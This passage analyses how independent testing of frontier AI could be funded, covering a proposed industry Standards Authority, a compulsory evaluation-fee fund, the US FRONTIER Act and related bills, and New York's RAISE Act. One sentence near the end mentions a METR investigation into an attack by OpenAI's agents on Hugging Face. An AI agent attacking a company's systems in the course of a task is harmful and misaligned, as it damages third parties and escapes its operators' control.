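*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea reached a draft executive order, which stalled because it lacked enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

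On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

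FINRA can discipline brokerages because its authority comes from a federal regulator. Without the government's involvement, a private association of developers would have only the powers its members agreed to give it, much like the AI Assessment Fund, and a member could presumably resign. No outside regulator would check whether the association was too lenient.

According to 李, the Authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, might lack the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to its work. The founders had also not decided which companies could or must join, so it was unclear which would pay. The group did not expect the first round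 of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models.

Competitors had begun to object before these details emerged. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to a few companies deciding what those guardrails should be and whose interests they protect. A compulsory body could meet part of this objection by giving smaller developers seats on its board and exempting them from its fees, which a private industry group has less reason to do.

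The Authority does not appear to have launched by 4 December 2026. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August, but he remained chair of Google DeepMind and planned to spend more time on policy. On 4 December he was at Buckingham Palace to support AI principles that King Charles had promoted. Those principles are not intended to shape a regulatory system (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

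The administration had meanwhile adopted a voluntary accord without a pooled fund. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it, and by December they had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because the companies hire their own auditors, the accord leaves in place the conflict of interest that a pooled fund would reduce.

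Amodei, whose company signed the accord, was by then calling for legislation. In an essay that Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026) summarises, he proposed compulsory audits by the government or licensed auditors. He argued that only a law can make all companies comply, because a single company can break a voluntary commitment. The same reasoning applies to a voluntary testing fund, although one company's absence would weaken the fund without necessarily ending it.

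### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that legislators impose an "evaluation fee", payable in advance. The law would let the fund enforce payment and build sufficient reserves. It would also set rules in advance for unused balances, refunds and insolvency. Frontier developers would pay first, and businesses that build AI into their products or use it in their work would contribute later, as the market for assessments grew.

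A fund administrator would collect the fees, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would operate under the body that licenses evaluators, which could be a government agency or an independent organisation, but would have its own governance and a budget that nobody could divert to other purposes. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would have any part in running it. A separate, publicly accountable body would approve the total budget and the fees, as the SEC does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. An independent auditor would examine the accounts every year and publish the results.

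This separation would prevent the administrator from raising the charge simply to get a larger staff, as an agency that sets and spends its own fees can. The body approving the charge would gain nothing from a bigger budget. Companies could still lobby that body to keep the fee low, so it would need the expertise to tell an inflated budget from a necessary one.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

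- **Core verification** pays for the assessments themselves, according to the expertise and monitoring that each one needs.
- **The protected reserve** pays for repeat studies, retests and responses to incidents.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** provides time-limited grants for training, proficiency tests and methods that any evaluator can use.
- **Public reporting** pays for compiling and publishing the combined findings of many assessments.
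- **Administration and oversight** covers the running of the fund, including security, financial audits, appeals and performance reviews.

The reserve is probably the most important protection after the compulsory fee. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto work paid for from it, so a developer could not prevent a second look at an embarrassing result by refusing to fund one. Written triggers, based on documented risks and evidence, would determine when the administrator could release the money. This should make it harder for officials to spend the reserve on routine work. Kalkar and colleagues do not specify how large the reserve or any other account should be.

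The grants for new entrants are meant to bring in more evaluators. If all the money went to completed assessments, the evaluators already in business would receive most of it, and the fund might soon depend on two or three of them. Kalkar and colleagues would keep decisions about these grants separate from decisions about licences and contracts, so that an evaluator could not use a grant to improve its chances of winning paid work.

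They also see a role for limited public funding. Their precedent is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Its research and review committees evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. A similar mix in AI would make the fund less dependent on the companies, provided the government did not use its share to influence the findings.

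### Following one payment

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and the law requires an assessment of whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Before the work began, the developer would pay a fee based on the expected workload, including how much the model had changed from its predecessor and how complicated the assessment would be. The fee would go into a pool with other developers' fees, and the administrator would divide the total among the five accounts.

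The administrator would then invite bids from licensed evaluators. Each bid would state the evaluator's methods, the evidence it needed and its price, and a committee would choose among the qualified bidders. If the winner asked for $3 million, for example, the money would come from the core verification account, and the developer would have no say in the price.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying the evaluator in instalments as it reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, delivering evidence that others can inspect and submitting the final assessment. With three equal instalments, the evaluator in this example would receive $1 million for each milestone. If it found partway through that it needed more information, the licensing body would have to review any resulting change to the budget, which would discourage evaluators from bidding low and then adding charges.

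The evaluator would earn $3 million whether or not it found a severe vulnerability. Kalkar and colleagues rule out paying for favourable results or paying extra for finding more failures, since a bounty could tempt evaluators to exaggerate minor problems. Evaluators would still have a financial interest in future assignments, but the fund would award those partly on the basis of quality reviews, so an evaluator would win more work by satisfying the reviewers rather than the developer.

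If the developer disputed the technical findings, a panel of other licensed evaluators could examine them, with the protected reserve paying for the review. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. The threat of unpaid work should encourage care, though it might discourage small evaluators from taking on difficult assessments that don't yet have reliable methods.

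The weakest point in this sequence may be the final payment. Kalkar and colleagues would withhold the findings from the administrator, because seeing them might affect its impartiality. But they also want it to accept the work only if certified evaluators carried it out and faithfully followed the approved plan. It is hard to judge whether evaluators followed the plan without examining what they did, and an account of a security test will often reveal what the test found. The licensing body would receive the full report, so it could check compliance and tell the administrator whether to pay. But under the proposal it would only review selected assessments periodically, and checking every one before payment would require many more staff.

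### What the compulsory fund still needs

The scheme cannot start without a statute, because a private organisation could copy the five accounts but could not compel developers to pay into them. Legislators would have to define who owed the fee, create or appoint the body that approved it, and give the administrator the power to collect it.

Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that several institutions their proposal relies on either do not exist or have no mandate for this work: the licensing body, the fund administrator, the organisations that would certify individual evaluators and those that would validate test methods. If the fund can pay only for certified evaluators' work, then on a strict reading it could not yet pay anyone, because nobody can certify them.

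Kalkar and colleagues would solve a similar problem in licensing by phasing in the requirements. At first the licensing body would check what it can verify now, such as an evaluator's technical expertise and quality controls, and it would require validated methods once they became available. The payment rules would also need to be phased in. During the transition, the administrator would have to rely on less settled evidence of competence, and officials would have more discretion over who got paid than under the finished design.

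Some of the safeguards do not require legislation. Koivula and Tlaie's non-profit could pay evaluators by milestone and keep a protected reserve, and so could the developers' Standards Authority if it decided to commission tests. A later statutory fund could use what either body learned about pricing and managing assessments, although neither body could collect from a developer that refused to contribute.

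## Fees in bills before the US Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have let CAISI charge large developers for its work, including testing models. Seven weeks later they introduced a narrower bill whose only fee would pay for a register of developers.

The change matters because Congress usually authorises a federal agency's spending in one law and provides the money in another, called an appropriation. A fee can avoid the need for a separate appropriation if the statute lets the agency keep and spend what it collects.

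### The June draft

The earlier text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that also deals with schools, employment data and cybersecurity. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the sponsors wanted comments before they introduced a bill. The draft would have given CAISI the formal authorisation from Congress that it has never had, along with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* presents the power to charge fees as an addition to that sum.

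The fee clause would let CAISI's director collect "reasonable fees" from large frontier developers and licensed IVOs to recover the centre's costs. A developer would count as large if it had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The director would set the fees by regulation, after publishing a proposal and taking comments. The fees could not exceed the centre's costs, but the draft has no dollar limit and no formula for dividing the fees among those who pay. The director could presumably choose equal shares, a percentage of revenue or a price per model.

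The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend it on any of the centre's listed duties without waiting for an appropriation. It could therefore pay for testing, since those duties include evaluating American AI systems and those of foreign competitors, supporting red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), and developing methods of testing. The scheme would have had all three parts of a full levy once the director had issued the regulation.

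However, the June draft permits a fee without requiring one, so a director could leave the whole cost to taxpayers. It also reserves none of the money for testing. CAISI could collect a large sum and spend most of it on other duties in the same list, such as identifying occupations that need AI training, developing tools to detect synthetic content and coordinating American participation in international forums.

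It could also spend an American developer's fee on testing a Chinese rival's model. The American developer did not create the rival's risk, though testing for it may be a sensible use of public money. The definition of a large developer is not limited to American companies, so the rival might owe a fee too, but the fee would be difficult to collect if the rival did no business in the United States.

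The cap on fees would rise with CAISI's spending, and CAISI would decide how much work to do within its duties. The draft also leaves open whether CAISI must subtract its appropriation before calculating fees. If its costs were $130 million in a year when Congress had provided the full $100 million, developers and IVOs might together owe the remaining $30 million or, on a literal reading, as much as $130 million.

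The fee regulation would have to settle that question. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate body approve their fund's budget and fees. Under the June draft, the main checks would be public comments on the regulation and a yearly report to two congressional committees on CAISI's budget.

The costs that CAISI could recover also do not quite match the work it could spend the fees on. For example, it could charge for handling developers' reports of safety incidents, but it could spend the fees only on a list of duties that does not mention those reports. A later version could easily have corrected this.

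Large developers would have had to hire a licensed IVO at least every six months to check their compliance and judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The fees would not have covered these assessments, so a developer would have paid the IVO under a contract and CAISI under the regulation. IVOs would probably have passed their own fees on to developers through higher prices. A new IVO with one or two clients would have found it harder to pass on its fees than an established one, unless the director had charged it less.

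The section containing CAISI's duties, funding and fees would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress voted to extend it. The government would have needed part of that time to appoint the director and write the fee regulation, so developers might have paid fees for about two years.

### The FRONTIER Act's registration fee

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It gives the government's main duties under the bill to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and does not mention CAISI.

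It also replaces the June draft's $500 million revenue test with two tiers. To enter a tier, a developer must exceed the computing threshold, which is still 10^26 operations, and meet both financial tests, which include its affiliates' money.

| Category | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| June draft: large developer | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | No test |
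| FRONTIER Act: large developer | More than $50 million over 36 months | At least $1 billion over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developer | More than $5 billion over 36 months | At least $10 billion over 36 months |

The June draft and the July version, the FRONTIER Act, would classify different companies as large developers. A laboratory that has earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI in each of the past three years would fall below the June draft's revenue threshold but would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. A company that earned $600 million a year and spent $200 million on AI would be large under the June draft only. The July version fits the purpose better in both cases, since the first company is much more likely to be building a frontier model.

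Because a developer must meet both tests, one that had spent $12 billion over three years but earned only $4 billion would not count as very large, although its models might be as dangerous as those of a more profitable rival. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could close this gap.

Large developers would have to register by filing a statement with their names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and renew it at least once a year. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the registered companies. The Under Secretary "shall charge and collect fees" sufficient to offset "the expenses of administering this subsection".

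That subsection covers only the register, so the fee could pay for clerical work but not for a model test, a review of an incident report or the licensing of an IVO. Very large developers would owe it too, because they must meet every duty of the tier below. Unlike the power in the June draft, the fee is mandatory. If the register cost $500,000 a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $50,000.

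The penalties are large compared with the fees. A company that paid late, filed false information or operated a frontier model without a current statement would face a civil penalty of $10,000 a day. In the example above, a developer that withheld its $50,000 would owe more in penalties than in fees by the sixth day. It also could not legally continue to develop or operate its models, since the bill makes payment a condition of doing so.

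Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act does not create an account for the fees or let the official spend them without an appropriation. Federal agencies ordinarily have to pay money they receive into the Treasury unless a statute provides otherwise, so the Under Secretary might collect the fee and still need Congress to fund the register. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the register but omits the fee, which is some indication that the sponsors did not expect it to matter much.

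### Audits that developers buy themselves

Developers would pay much more for the audits and assessments that the FRONTIER Act would require them to buy. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would need technical expertise but not an IVO licence. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make any payment depend on the findings.

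A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other safety measures were good enough. The compliance auditor would not judge this, so a developer could pass the compliance audit by following a weak framework.

The bill bans payments that depend on the result only for compliance audits. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, which could add the same ban. Putting the ban in the statute would be safer, because an IVO's judgement is more open to argument than a compliance auditor's and therefore easier to influence.

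The Under Secretary could require the developer to obtain an additional assessment, for instance to check an earlier finding or after a serious incident. Kalkar and colleagues would fund similar repeat studies from a protected reserve, but the bill provides no reserve, and the developer would presumably pay for the assessment. The developer's consent would not be needed, but the evaluator would still be working for the company it examined.

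The FRONTIER Act charges IVOs nothing for a licence. That makes it cheaper for new evaluators to enter the market, which supporters of the bill consider important. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill because it would license competing organisations and let each improve its own methods. But the free licence also removes income that the June draft had given the licensing office.

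No money from these audits and assessments would enter a pooled fund. The bill is therefore mostly a mandatory audit scheme with a registration fee. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of the IVOs. Those reports could eventually provide evidence for a pooled fund, or show that one was unnecessary.

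### An office without a budget

Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs and criteria for deciding when a developer has substantially changed a model. The office would also have to set up confidential channels by then for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks. After that, it would review developers' reports, settle disputes over what they could redact and advise the Secretary of Commerce on emergency orders to restrict a model.

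The FRONTIER Act creates the position of Under Secretary in a single definition, which says that the Secretary of Commerce makes the appointment. It authorises no money for the office and grants no special hiring powers. The June draft included $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary. That salary would still be low for a leading AI researcher, but it could help the government recruit people willing to take a pay cut.

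The missing budget could delay independent assessment. The June draft would have required large developers to hire an IVO within a year of enactment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer's deadline depends on when the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take a client. If the office lacked the staff to process applications, the duty would not begin.

Supporters could point out that private evaluators would reduce the government's work by doing expensive technical tasks, but the licensing decision is itself technical. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An official without expert staff would have to trust the applicant's own account of its methods.

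The Department of Commerce would also need expertise to issue emergency orders. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the danger in question, the department would normally have to apply them to the developer's model before issuing a final order. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring a government test, and no fee would fund it.

A better defence is that Congress can provide money without authorising it first. CAISI has operated without a formal authorisation. The new office could likewise receive an appropriation, or the Secretary could move staff and money to it from elsewhere in the Commerce Department. But its budget would depend on decisions that Congress and the department could easily reverse, which would make it harder to hire specialists on a 180-day deadline.

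The loss may be partly due to how the sponsors divided the June draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into bills that each committee could handle separately. The Science Committee, which oversees federal research, worked on CAISI, the testing centre, while the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in a different bill. This could explain why the FRONTIER Act omits CAISI, but the sponsors could still have given the new office its own funding.

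Trahan has since proposed a partial remedy. On 19 November she outlined revisions that would establish an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A proper office would improve on a line in the definitions, but whether it could pay its staff depends on the bill text, which had not appeared by 29 November.

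### Other federal proposals

The U.S. House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would fund CAISI entirely with taxpayers' money, with no fee on developers. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, a fifth of the annual amount in the Great American draft. The version of 16 June still had blanks for the sponsor's name and the bill number.

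The centre would test frontier systems under voluntary agreements with developers, including in classified evaluations of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It would have no power to regulate and would close after five years unless Congress extended it. It could offer higher pay to attract experts, but only for up to 15 appointments. This limit is loosely worded and might also cover ordinary staff. Either way, the centre would be small compared with the hundreds of auditing staff that Stein and colleagues thought a public testing body might need.

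Even if both bills passed, this money could not fund the FRONTIER Act's new office, because Congress would be authorising the money only for the centre. Developers would pay for their own IVOs and taxpayers for a modest programme of voluntary testing, but the office that licensed the IVOs would still need a budget.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them. A developer that refused would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the penalty but mentions no fee for the tests, so the department would presumably pay for them.

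Penalties would fund a testing programme less reliably than a levy, because they would raise nothing if every developer complied. The bill would, however, give Congress a later opportunity to charge developers. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licensing and certification, and Congress could attach a fee to either. The original programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

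Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), is about shutting systems down rather than testing them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

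According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million at American cloud-computing prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These thresholds apply to a single system, whereas the FRONTIER Act adds up a whole group's revenue and spending. The bill would not cover a model that a company used only internally, even if it had cost billions to train. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

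Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has gone further with a framework for a National AI Charter Act. AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. Those facilities would need a budget. Collecting a fee at charter renewal would be convenient, but an annual fee would match the work better because ten years is a long time in this field.

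### The end of the present Congress

The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Great American draft never became a single bill, but eleven bills carrying most of its contents cleared the Science Committee in July. Saxena reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

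The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the separate pieces could be combined for a December floor vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the bill was still being revised at the end of November. The Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

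The election could make a broader fee more likely, though nobody has promised one. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could seek stronger safeguards in the new Congress instead of accepting the concessions in the current bill. Trahan will be in the majority and could restore the fee clause from the June draft with a few changes: a duty to charge, a share reserved for testing and a clear rule on subtracting the appropriation.

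Some Democrats have suggested a special panel on AI, which could consider safety rules and CAISI's funding together. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. If they succeed, a sponsor who wants one bill to set safety rules and fund testing may again have to split it.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. This would probably block a state law that made developers fund independent testing, although courts might have to decide whether a fee alone was a substantive obligation. Trahan's November revisions would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would leave more room for a state fee.

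## Fees in US state bills and laws

From 1 January 2027, New York can charge the largest AI developers for the cost of overseeing them. California's legislature considered a similar fee in 2024 but removed it before passing the bill. In both states, the fee would fund an office that mainly handled documents, with no stated power to test models. Other states have focused on evaluators, either by licensing them or by requiring developers to hire them.

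### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in the California Legislature in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some models fine-tuned from them. Before releasing such a model, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer would also have had to certify its compliance every year, under penalty of perjury.

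A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received these certificates. As introduced, the bill placed the division in the Department of Technology, according to Digital Policy Alert. An early text from the California Legislature allowed the division to charge fees. By July 2024 legislators had moved it to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models.

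The 3 July version required the division to charge fees, including one for submitting a certificate, but capped them at the reasonable costs of running the division and its board. Developers would have filed a certificate within 30 days of a model's first release and then annually while it remained in use, so a company with several models might have paid several times a year. The word "including" allowed other fees, perhaps on operators of large computing clusters, who also had duties under the bill.

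The division's work would have been mostly administrative and advisory. It would have:

- reviewed the certificates and published summaries of them;
- published anonymised reports of safety incidents;
- advised the attorney general on possible violations;
- written guidance for developers and auditors, and model instructions for juries;
- updated the computing thresholds every year.

None of these duties involved testing models or ordering others to test them. Developers would have run the tests described in their own safety protocols and, from 2028, hired an outside auditor each year to check their compliance.

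An earlier draft would have had the division accredit auditors for three years at a time and required developers to obtain a certificate from one of them. The July amendments replaced accreditation with guidance on good auditing practice, so the fee would not have paid even for checking whether auditors were competent.

The division's fees would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which it could have used only after the legislature appropriated the money. Developers could therefore have paid in full while the division waited for a budget. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 avoided this problem by letting CAISI spend its fees directly.

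The California Assembly removed the division, along with the fee and the fund, from SB 1047 in amendments dated 19 and 22 August, about a week before both houses passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but signing it would not have restored the fee.

Wiener's next frontier AI bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire one, but they deleted it from the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

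### New York's assessment on developers

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amended text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

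The Act charges "large frontier developers", which it defines by the same thresholds as the federal June draft: 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in New York, even in part, wherever the company has its headquarters. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

Each large developer must file a disclosure statement, much like the one in the federal FRONTIER Act, and renew it at least every two years. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, will also charge these developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the Act, including indirect costs. A developer that has not filed a statement and paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

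This charge is much broader than the FRONTIER Act's registration fee, because it also covers the work of DFS's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT will receive reports of safety incidents within 72 hours of discovery, collect regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and write regulations. From 2028 it will publish an annual report on what it has learned.

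The assessment in New York's law is a cost-recovery fee. It meets the first two parts of the definition of a full levy, because payment is compulsory and a general rule determines who owes it. The law is the closest to a testing levy among the enacted state measures discussed here, because it is the only one that requires frontier developers to fund a public body that oversees them.

### How New York will divide the bill

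The Act does not specify what the "pro rata" shares must be proportional to. DFS could charge every large developer the same amount, charge more to those with higher revenue, or base charges on how much work each company creates for the office. The Act sets no maximum charge, but the total cannot exceed the cost of administering the law.

DFS already charges cryptocurrency businesses for their supervision. According to Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know*, each company's bill has two parts. One depends on the value of its transactions and the assets it holds for customers, a rough measure of how much supervision it needs. The other is an equal share of the remaining cost. An AI fee would need a different measure of supervisory work, since a model's danger has little to do with the value of the transactions it handles.

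New York's former Banking Department, whose work DFS took over, funded itself entirely from assessments on the institutions it regulated, according to *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 3 § 501.1*. The RAISE Act extends this way of paying for supervision to a new industry. It also gives the task to a department that already knows how to calculate and collect assessments, which a new AI agency would have to learn.

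The RAISE Act's penalties for late payment are weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act. After a hearing, DIGIT may impose $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file a statement or to correct false information. For an unpaid assessment, the RAISE Act allows a sum equal to the amount owed, which could mean either doubling the debt or simply recovering it. On the second reading, a company would lose little by paying late, unless the state enforced the ban on operating without payment. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to detail how the state would enforce the law against companies that fail to register.

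It is also unclear which costs the state can recover. The assessment covers the cost of "administering" the obligations in the Act, which probably includes DIGIT's own inquiries. The attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer could object to paying for that unit's lawyers while they prepare to sue it.

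### What the New York money can pay for

The Act gives DIGIT no express power to test models or hire evaluators. The office will work mainly from what developers send it. It may write rules that require additional reports or publications, such as an account of what a company learned after an incident. A developer would have good grounds to challenge an order to hand over an unreleased model for testing, because that would go well beyond a reporting requirement.

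DIGIT could still reasonably argue that spending some of the money on outside experts is a cost of administering the Act. A large developer violates the Act if it breaks its own published safety framework, and officials may need technical help to recognise a violation. However, the experts would be studying records that the developer had chosen to produce, much as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Such a review can expose weak reasoning but is less likely to reveal a dangerous capability that the developer never tested for.

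DFS's rules for cryptocurrency businesses show how a legislature or regulator could explicitly provide for outside examiners. Under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.6*, when an outside examiner reviews a licensed business, DFS can bill that business for the cost of the contract and part of the department's overheads. Britain's skilled-person reviews are paid for in a similar way. The RAISE Act has no comparable clause. DFS also has less authority over AI developers, because they only file a disclosure statement, whereas cryptocurrency businesses hold licences from the department.

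According to CSIS, the first version of New York's bill required independent evaluation, but the requirement "faced fierce opposition" and was gone from the text that Hochul signed. Large developers must instead describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A company could meet the second requirement by disclosing that they were involved very little.

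New York has a testing programme, but developers' assessments do not fund it. On 10 November 2026, Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers belonging to Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions.

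The centre's initial funding was a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). These sources resemble those that Hatheway recommended for a network of independent institutes. They keep the centre financially independent of the developers. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the researchers can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, which rules out unreleased models.

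New York therefore has one body that can charge developers and another that can test their models, but the two are only loosely connected. The Paypers reports that the Binghamton centre will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Under the present law, DFS might be able to pay for that help from the assessments, since reviewing frameworks is close to the office's existing duties. Paying the centre to test models would be much harder to justify as a cost of administering disclosure rules.

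A fairly short amendment could connect the assessments to testing. It would have to let DFS spend the money on testing, authorise DIGIT to order particular tests, and require developers to give the testers access. With the first two changes, the assessments would meet all three parts of the definition of a levy, and the third would make the tests more useful. Hochul has said she will explore ways to build on the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, though any expansion would depend on Congress leaving states free to act.

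DIGIT would also need to grow. In September 2026, WRFA reported DIGIT's first full-time appointment, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He joined DFS staff already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due in the following months. An office like this can process disclosures from a handful of companies, but it would need different expertise to choose tests and judge whether evaluators ran them properly.

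### Licences for evaluators

California's legislature returned to the subject in 2026, when it passed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill requires the Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). To qualify, an organisation must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues list the bill among the enacted measures.

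SB 813 does not require developers to use a certified evaluator, though they may want an evaluation to reassure customers. Certification also brings no public funding. The law therefore makes competent evaluators easier to identify but does not ensure that anyone pays them.

Stan illustrates the cost of an investigation with one that METR carried out in 2026 into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. Under SB 813, METR could seek official recognition of its independence and methods, but it would still need either $400,000 in funding or free access.

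A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In their summary of the two laws, Kalkar and colleagues mention no fee for certification or registration. If the agency does charge one to cover its paperwork, the evaluators will owe it and receive no money from it.

Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a voluntary licence. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are rigorous enough for the risks they assess. A pooled fund would make the independence requirement easier to meet, since an organisation that earns most of its income directly from AI developers may have trouble proving its independence.

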